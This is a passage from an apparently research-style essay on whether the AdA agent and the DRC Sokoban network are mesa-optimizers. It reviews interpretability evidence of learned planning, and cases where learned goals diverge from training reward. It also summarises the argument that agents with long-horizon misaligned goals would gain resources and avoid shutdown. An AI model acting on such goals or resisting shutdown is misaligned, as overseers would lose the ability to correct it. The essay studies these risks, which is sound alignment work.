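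AdA therefore passes a weaker test than the one the critic proposed. It adapts to tasks too varied for the Dark Room heuristic, but nobody has reported that it can learn a task of a different kind. A fairer trial would put the frozen agent in a world with rules that XLand can't express, such as objects that only work ten seconds after the player drops them. Success would mainly support the claim that AdA has learned a general learning procedure. It would also be some evidence that AdA searches, since a fixed set of heuristics would be less likely to succeed, but a general learner doesn't have to search.

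### Whether AdA has an objective of its own

Even if AdA does search, the argument also requires that the objective guiding its search differ from the one its developers intended. The tests of AdA are poorly suited to finding such a difference, because AdA receives both its goal and its reward as inputs.

XLand gives reward exactly when the goal is satisfied, so AdA's goal and reward inputs always agree. An agent that tries to satisfy the stated goal will behave the same way as one that tries to increase its reward input. This is the same ambiguity as in the maze where every door is red. An experimenter could distinguish the two by telling AdA to hold a black cube while rewarding it for holding a yellow sphere. The result would show which input guides AdA's behaviour, but not whether AdA searches.

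Ngo and colleagues say that a policy plans towards internally represented goals if it consistently selects behaviour by predicting whether it will lead to some favoured set of outcomes. Their clearest example is PlaNet, an agent with a built-in planning procedure. PlaNet estimates the current state of the world, generates many possible action sequences, and predicts where each would lead. A learned reward model scores the predicted results, and PlaNet refines its plan towards the best of them. If the reward model has learned a robust representation of which outcomes are desirable, those outcomes are PlaNet's goals.

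AdA has no built-in procedure of this kind, and its network outputs action probabilities directly. Ngo and colleagues point out that a single network could still represent outcomes, predictions and plans implicitly in its weights and activations. They cite agents trained to navigate or to solve Sokoban puzzles as evidence that the elements needed for such planning can arise, but they say it is an open question how much existing systems plan this way. Their own argument relies only on the prediction that such planning will become much more common.

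They also cite *Uncovering Mesa-Optimization Algorithms in Transformers*, in which von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues looked inside Transformers and found both an objective and a simple algorithm for optimizing it. This finding, which led them to propose that the architecture is biased towards mesa-optimization, is stronger evidence of a learned optimizer than adaptation alone. However, the networks were predicting sequences, so they optimized the fit of a prediction. The argument for misalignment is about optimizers that choose actions for their effects on the world, which this sort doesn't do.

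Ngo and colleagues distinguish an agent that becomes incompetent in new situations from one that competently pursues the wrong goal. They describe an experiment in which agents earned reward by opening boxes, each of which required a key. Boxes outnumbered keys in training, so every key was worth collecting. When keys outnumbered boxes, the agents still collected far more keys than they could use. AdA's failure at Spacer Tool looks like incompetence, but its tendency to take the left-hand path would be closer to pursuing an unintended goal if it came from a preference for black cubes.

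### Experiments that could reveal an objective

Jan Leike's version of meta-RL, in which the agent never sees its reward, would be more informative. An experimenter could remove the goal and the reward from AdA's inputs in XLand and always reward it for the same thing, such as holding a purple sphere. The production rules would still vary, so the agent would have to discover how to make the sphere in each new task. After training, the experimenter could give it ingredients for either a purple cube or a yellow sphere. If it skilfully worked out how to make one of them, its choice would reveal something about what it had learned to pursue.

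Leike admits that it is in a way unreasonable to expect an agent to know which feature its developers cared about. The worry is that the agent may competently pursue the wrong one. *What is inner alignment?* suggests retraining the agent on the new tasks, provided that the developers have a reward function they trust for those tasks. They would also have to notice the change in tasks in time. An agent's own behaviour can cause such a change. For example, a game-playing system that is rude to its users might drive some away and end up with players who prefer different games.

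Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, ran choice tests of this kind on 108 agents trained to reach objects in small mazes. Some agents trained on the same object throughout, such as a red cross, while others trained on one object for three million steps and then on another for three million more. Brown and Young then gave each agent 276 pairs of objects to choose between, including some with colours and shapes that the agents had never seen. Each agent played 100 episodes with each pair.

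The choices were surprisingly orderly. Brown and Young gave every object a score for each agent and modelled the probability of choosing A over B as

1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B)).

They fitted the scores on three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict the rest. In about 90% of cases, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often, although training hadn't required consistent preferences between unfamiliar objects. Preferences from the first stage of training also persisted after the second, even for features that the second goal didn't have.

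Shape usually influenced the agents' choices more than colour did. But in the earlier gem experiment the agent followed colour, so it is hard to predict which feature an agent will follow. The orderly scores don't show that the agents search, since a controller could also produce them.

### From a learned objective to misalignment

Ngo and colleagues expect more advanced agents to learn goals that consistently correlate with reward, and they give three reasons why some of those goals would be misaligned. Developers may consistently reward the wrong thing, for instance when human judges prefer convincing but false answers. An agent may come to care about the feedback mechanism itself, such as the number a supervisor records. Some feature of the environment may also happen to accompany reward across many tasks, as acquiring resources often does.

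AdA's training gives limited support to these concerns. A program checks whether the goal is satisfied, so there are no human judges to mislead. The goals vary across 500,000 games, which should weaken most accidental links between reward and any particular object. The feedback mechanism is the most plausible source of concern, because the number on AdA's reward input is perfectly correlated with its reward. But in XLand, the only way to raise that number is to satisfy the goal.

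Ngo and colleagues are most concerned about goals that apply over long periods and in unprecedented situations, since an agent with such goals would have reason to gain resources and avoid shutdown. AdA's standard training episodes lasted at most four minutes, and its memory was erased after each one. It could still have learned a goal that extends beyond a single episode, but its training gave it no reward for acting on one.

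## What evidence of internal search looks like

AdA trains with a learned model that predicts rewards and values a few steps ahead, and *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* calls the training algorithm model-based. But nothing in AdA's design makes it plan by running this model forward before it acts.

The Adaptive Agent is trained with Muesli, an algorithm introduced by Hessel, Danihelka and colleagues (2021). Their paper distinguishes three uses for a learned model. Learning to predict can give the network better internal representations, the predictions can improve the training updates, and the agent can use the model to plan its next action. MuZero, an earlier DeepMind system, does all three. Before each move, it uses its model to simulate many possible sequences of actions, then favours the first action that the search tried most often. Muesli leaves out the planning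 and draws each action directly from the policy network.

Muesli does compare actions, but only during training. For each possible action a, the model predicts the reward r̂(a) and the value v̂(a) one step ahead. Leaving out a rescaling step, training then moves the policy π towards the improved policy π*, in which the probability of each action is proportional to

π(a) × exp(clip(r̂(a) + γv̂(a) − v̂, −1, 1)).

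Here v̂ is the estimated value of the current situation, and "clip" keeps the difference between −1 and 1. An action that looks better than average gains weight, by a factor of at most about 2.7. This procedure scores options and favours the best ones, but it is part of the base optimizer and stops when the researchers freeze the weights.

Without planning, Muesli nearly matched MuZero across 57 Atari games, with a median score of 1,041% of the human level against MuZero's 1,047%. In Go on a small board, it won about 75% of its games against Pachi, a program that ran 10,000 simulations per move. So strong play in a game that seems to require search is poor evidence that a network searches. But Muesli won more often when Hessel and colleagues added a MuZero-style search at test time only, so what its network had learned did not fully replace search.

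### Room for a learned search

Training could still have encoded a search procedure in AdA's weights. AdA's memory would let it spread the search over many steps, and even a ten-second trial has 75 steps.

AdA's memory limits how far an internal search could build on its own stored results. Its Transformer has six layers, and each layer looks up what the layer below it produced at earlier steps, so information moves up one layer with each lookup. It can return to the bottom layer only through AdA's actions, because the last action and the image and reward that follow it are inputs at the next step. Without that route, a chain of stored results can be only six layers long, however long the trial lasts. A recurrent network doesn't have this limit, because it feeds its whole memory back in at every step. Neither does the AdA variant with a recurrent summariser, which DeepMind used for longer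 episodes.

Six layers may be enough for a shallow search. A layer does many things in parallel, so the network could score all fifteen pairs of six objects at once. It would be harder to fit in a search that works backwards through four rules, hits a dead end and restarts from an earlier point, because those steps have to happen in sequence.

### Trying things out and comparing plans

In Two Doors, one of the hand-made test tasks, the goal object is behind one of two large objects at opposite ends of the world. The player has time to reach only one per trial. It can't work out which is right by thinking, so it has to pick one, look, and remember the result. Like pulling levers, this is search by real attempts. Much of AdA's improvement on tasks with hidden rules could come from this kind of search.

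Internal search becomes useful when the agent already knows enough to predict results. AdA solved a version of Small Workstation that the human players didn't, in which all the rules are visible. It has eight objects, and the player must trigger five rules, some of them more than once, whereas the chains in AdA's training had at most four. Solving it is probably the closest thing to planning in AdA's published results. Still, an agent could complete such a chain without planning, by repeatedly triggering any visible rule whose ingredients are at hand.

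The demonstration experiments suggest that AdA may have trouble with long plans. When a solution takes one or two rules, AdA usually triggers the right ones immediately after seeing them once. With three or more, it tends to remember only some of them and goes back to exploring. However, it may be failing to store the demonstration rather than failing to plan.

Some language models compare options by writing out their reasoning before they answer. *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?* (Hanna and Corrado, 2025) treats this written reasoning as a series of actions that the policy chooses, distinct from computation inside the policy. AdA has no such actions. Its closest equivalent is standing still, which uses up time in the task.

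Any planning by AdA would therefore have to happen in its activations, the numbers its layers compute at each step. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* reports scores, movement paths, computing costs and the effects of demonstrations, but no analysis of activations. Researchers have analyzed the activations of a different agent, and their work shows what good evidence of internal search would be.

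### A network that plans

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets in a small walled grid. The player can't pull, so one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. In 2019, Guez and colleagues trained a recurrent network called DRC on the game by model-free RL, which gives the agent no explicit model to plan with. DRC's memory has three layers of 32 channels each. Each channel is a grid of numbers laid out like the board, and the network updates all of them three times before each move. DRC solves more puzzles when it gets extra time before its first move. This suggests planning, but learned rules of thumb might produce the same effect.

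Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, examined the internals of a model-free agent for evidence of planning. They count an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them, and they tested for each of these in turn.

First, they looked for plans. They trained simple classifiers, called linear probes, to predict whether and from which direction the agent would next step onto each square, and whether and in which direction it would next push a box off it. The probes' input was the 32 numbers that one layer stores for that square. They did far better than similar probes that saw only the board, so the network itself had computed much of what the agent would do.

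Next, the researchers watched the plans form, with routes growing forwards from boxes and backwards from targets. In some puzzles, the network first drew a short route that a wall or another box blocked, then replaced it with a longer one. When they made the agent stand still for five moves, the probes' predictions became more accurate over the 15 extra updates.

A probe can find information that a network never uses, so the last test matters most. The researchers built puzzles with a short route and a long one, which the agent normally solves by the short route. They then edited the agent's memory. They added the pattern of numbers that the probe associates with "never" to every square on the short route, and the pattern for the first move along the long route to the start of that route. Depending on the layer, the agent then took the long route in 90% to 99% of attempts, compared with 28%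 to 34% with random patterns of similar size. Edits to make it push a box the long way round worked in 56% to 81% of attempts, compared with 4% to 32% with random patterns.

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) went on to trace how the network computes its plans. The researchers studied a DRC trained for two billion steps and found they could read its plans without a probe, because 59 of its 96 channels, which they call path channels, store future movements directly. In a "box down" channel, for instance, a high number at a square means that the network will push a box down from there. Some path channels cover roughly the next ten moves and others cover moves further ahead, so the network can store two pushes from the same square at different times.

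The network builds its plan using kernels, small grids of weights that it applies at every square. One set of kernels marks the first squares of a route next to the boxes and targets. Others extend the route one square at a time, forwards from a box and backwards from a target. The kernels that extend a route straight ahead are stronger than those that turn it, so a route keeps going straight until something blocks it.

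Walls and other obstacles put negative numbers in the path channels. When a route runs into a wall, the kernels that extended it carry the negative number back along it, and the route fades back to the last fork. A branch that had been too weak to grow can then replace it. This is backtracking, which many search programs use. In one large puzzle, the researchers forced the numbers at a wall to be positive, and the network drew its route straight through the wall. Where short-term channels conflict at a square, they suppress each other until only the strongest remains.

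To measure how much the network relies on the path channels, the researchers erased what those channels had stored from earlier steps, leaving only what the network could recompute from its latest observation. The share of puzzles it solved fell by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%. There are more path channels than other channels, but erasing a random 37 of them still caused a 41.3% drop.

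The researchers also edited channels at 10,000 moments in play to change the agent's next action. Editing the box and agent channels together succeeded 88.1% of the time. Editing the channels that store only the next move succeeded up to 99.7% of the time, but this isn't evidence of planning, since any agent must represent its next move somewhere.

### Whether the Sokoban network is a mesa-optimizer

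Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that mesa-optimizers that act in an environment exist, and that DRC is one. The evidence for the search is strong. DRC generates routes, abandons those that fail and settles on one before pushing the box. It does this piece by piece, so it never compares the total scores of several finished plans, but many ordinary search programs don't do that either.

The evidence for an explicitly represented objective is weaker. The researchers compare the numbers in the path channels to a Q function, which estimates how good each action is in each situation. Targets contribute positive numbers and obstacles negative ones, and the network selects the option with the higher number. But the same numbers also make up the plan. Nobody has found a separate objective in DRC that could be read or replaced, as the reward model in an agent like PlaNet could be.

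DRC's criterion for choosing routes differs slightly from its reward. Training deducted 0.1 for every step, so shorter solutions earned more, but the path channels don't record how long a route is. DRC usually picks the shorter route because that route is the first to connect the box to the target. To separate length from order of completion, the researchers started the network with two partly drawn routes in its memory, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each two squares short of completion. The network chose the longer one. When the longer route had three squares left and the shorter one had two, it chose the shorter.

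So the network selects the route that connects soonest, while training rewarded taking the fewest steps. In normal play the two nearly always coincide, as doors and red things do in the maze where every door is red. This is a real example of a learned objective that differs from the reward, but it is harmless because the network still puts the boxes on the targets. The researchers had to write routes into the network's memory to make the difference visible.

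DRC also supports the claim that training can produce a search that nobody programmed. The competition between directions appeared within the first 1% of training, and four other training runs produced the same kinds of channels and kernels. But researchers may have been aiming for planning. Hanna and Corrado list DRC among the specialised architectures researchers used to try to induce it, although Bush and colleagues call it a generic agent. DRC's memory has the same layout as the board, and its repeated updates suit a procedure that extends routes square by square. Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in a different type of network that plays Sokoban, and in a DRC trained on a simple version of Pac-Man. They say it is still unknown whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment. Taufeeque and colleagues warn that a Transformer might learn a different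 algorithm, and they can't yet explain how their network decides when to switch between boxes.

Unlike DRC, AdA also has to learn hidden rules as it goes. DRC plays Sokoban, where the whole board is visible and the rules never change, so it can plan without learning anything new about how its world works. DRC is therefore good evidence that training can produce internal search, but it provides little evidence about whether learning from trial to trial requires such search.

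### What other in-context learners compute

For some tasks, the best possible learner needs only a running total. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* cites a 2020 paper by Mikulik and colleagues for the finding that memory-based meta-RL can learn Bayes-optimal strategies, which earn the most reward on average given how common each task is. The running number for the two unreliable levers is an example. Each result multiplies or divides the odds that the left lever is the good one by 3, so when the number is n, the odds are 3ⁿ to 1. Pulling either lever is equally informative, so the best strategy is to pull the one more likely to be good. A network that keeps this number and follows that strategy is Bayes-optimal, using a compressed statistical summary and no search. On harder tasks, working out the optimal strategy may take a lot of looking ahead, but training can do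 that in advance and leave the network with the resulting rule.

The dark-room agent that Wang, Xue and colleagues tested also relied on a compressed summary, but their tests don't show how it turned a room's layout into a route.

The Transformers that von Oswald and colleagues examined had learned an update rule. Taufeeque and colleagues describe what such networks do as linear regression. Suppose the network has seen pairs (x₁, y₁), (x₂, y₂) and so on, and must predict y for a new x. One way is to predict w·x, choosing w to make the error ½Σ(yᵢ − w·xᵢ)² small. A single step of gradient descent from w = 0, with step size η, gives the prediction

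η Σ yᵢ(xᵢ·x).

This is a sum of the stored answers, each weighted by how closely its xᵢ matches the new x. A simplified attention layer can compute exactly this sum, because attention matches the current input against stored ones. The computation is an update rule, not a search among possible actions, and Taufeeque and colleagues don't count it as agentic behaviour.

*Agentic Transformers Provably Learn to Search via Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studies a situation closer to AdA's, in which an agent looks for a goal hidden at the end of one branch of a tree. The agent sees only where it is and whether it has reached a fork, a dead end or the goal. It can move down a branch or back up, and it earns a reward only at the goal.

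Yang and colleagues prove that RL can teach a small, simplified Transformer to explore such trees by depth-first search, which means following one branch to its end, backing up to the last fork and trying the next branch. The network has two attention heads, which are separate lookups into its memory. One finds the branches the agent has already tried at the current fork and makes the agent less likely to repeat them. The other detects a dead end and makes the agent more likely to turn back. After training on trees one and two levels deep, the agent also succeeds on deeper ones. If some branches are more likely than others to contain the goal, training that discounts later rewards teaches the agent to try those branches first.

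This is a search algorithm, learned from reward alone and run with frozen weights. But the agent never predicts what is at the end of a branch. It has to walk down each one to find out. AdA could be doing the same with pairs of objects, trying them to see what happens without predicting the result.

The methods that worked on DRC could help distinguish planning from search by trial and error in the environment. A researcher could give AdA a puzzle with visible rules, one of which leads to a dead end, and train a probe to predict which objects AdA will combine. If AdA plans internally, the probe might first predict the dead-end combination, then switch to another before AdA touches anything. If AdA searches by acting, the prediction would switch only after the objects had vanished. To test whether AdA acts on the plan, the researcher could edit the predicted combination and check whether AdA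 carries out the edited version.
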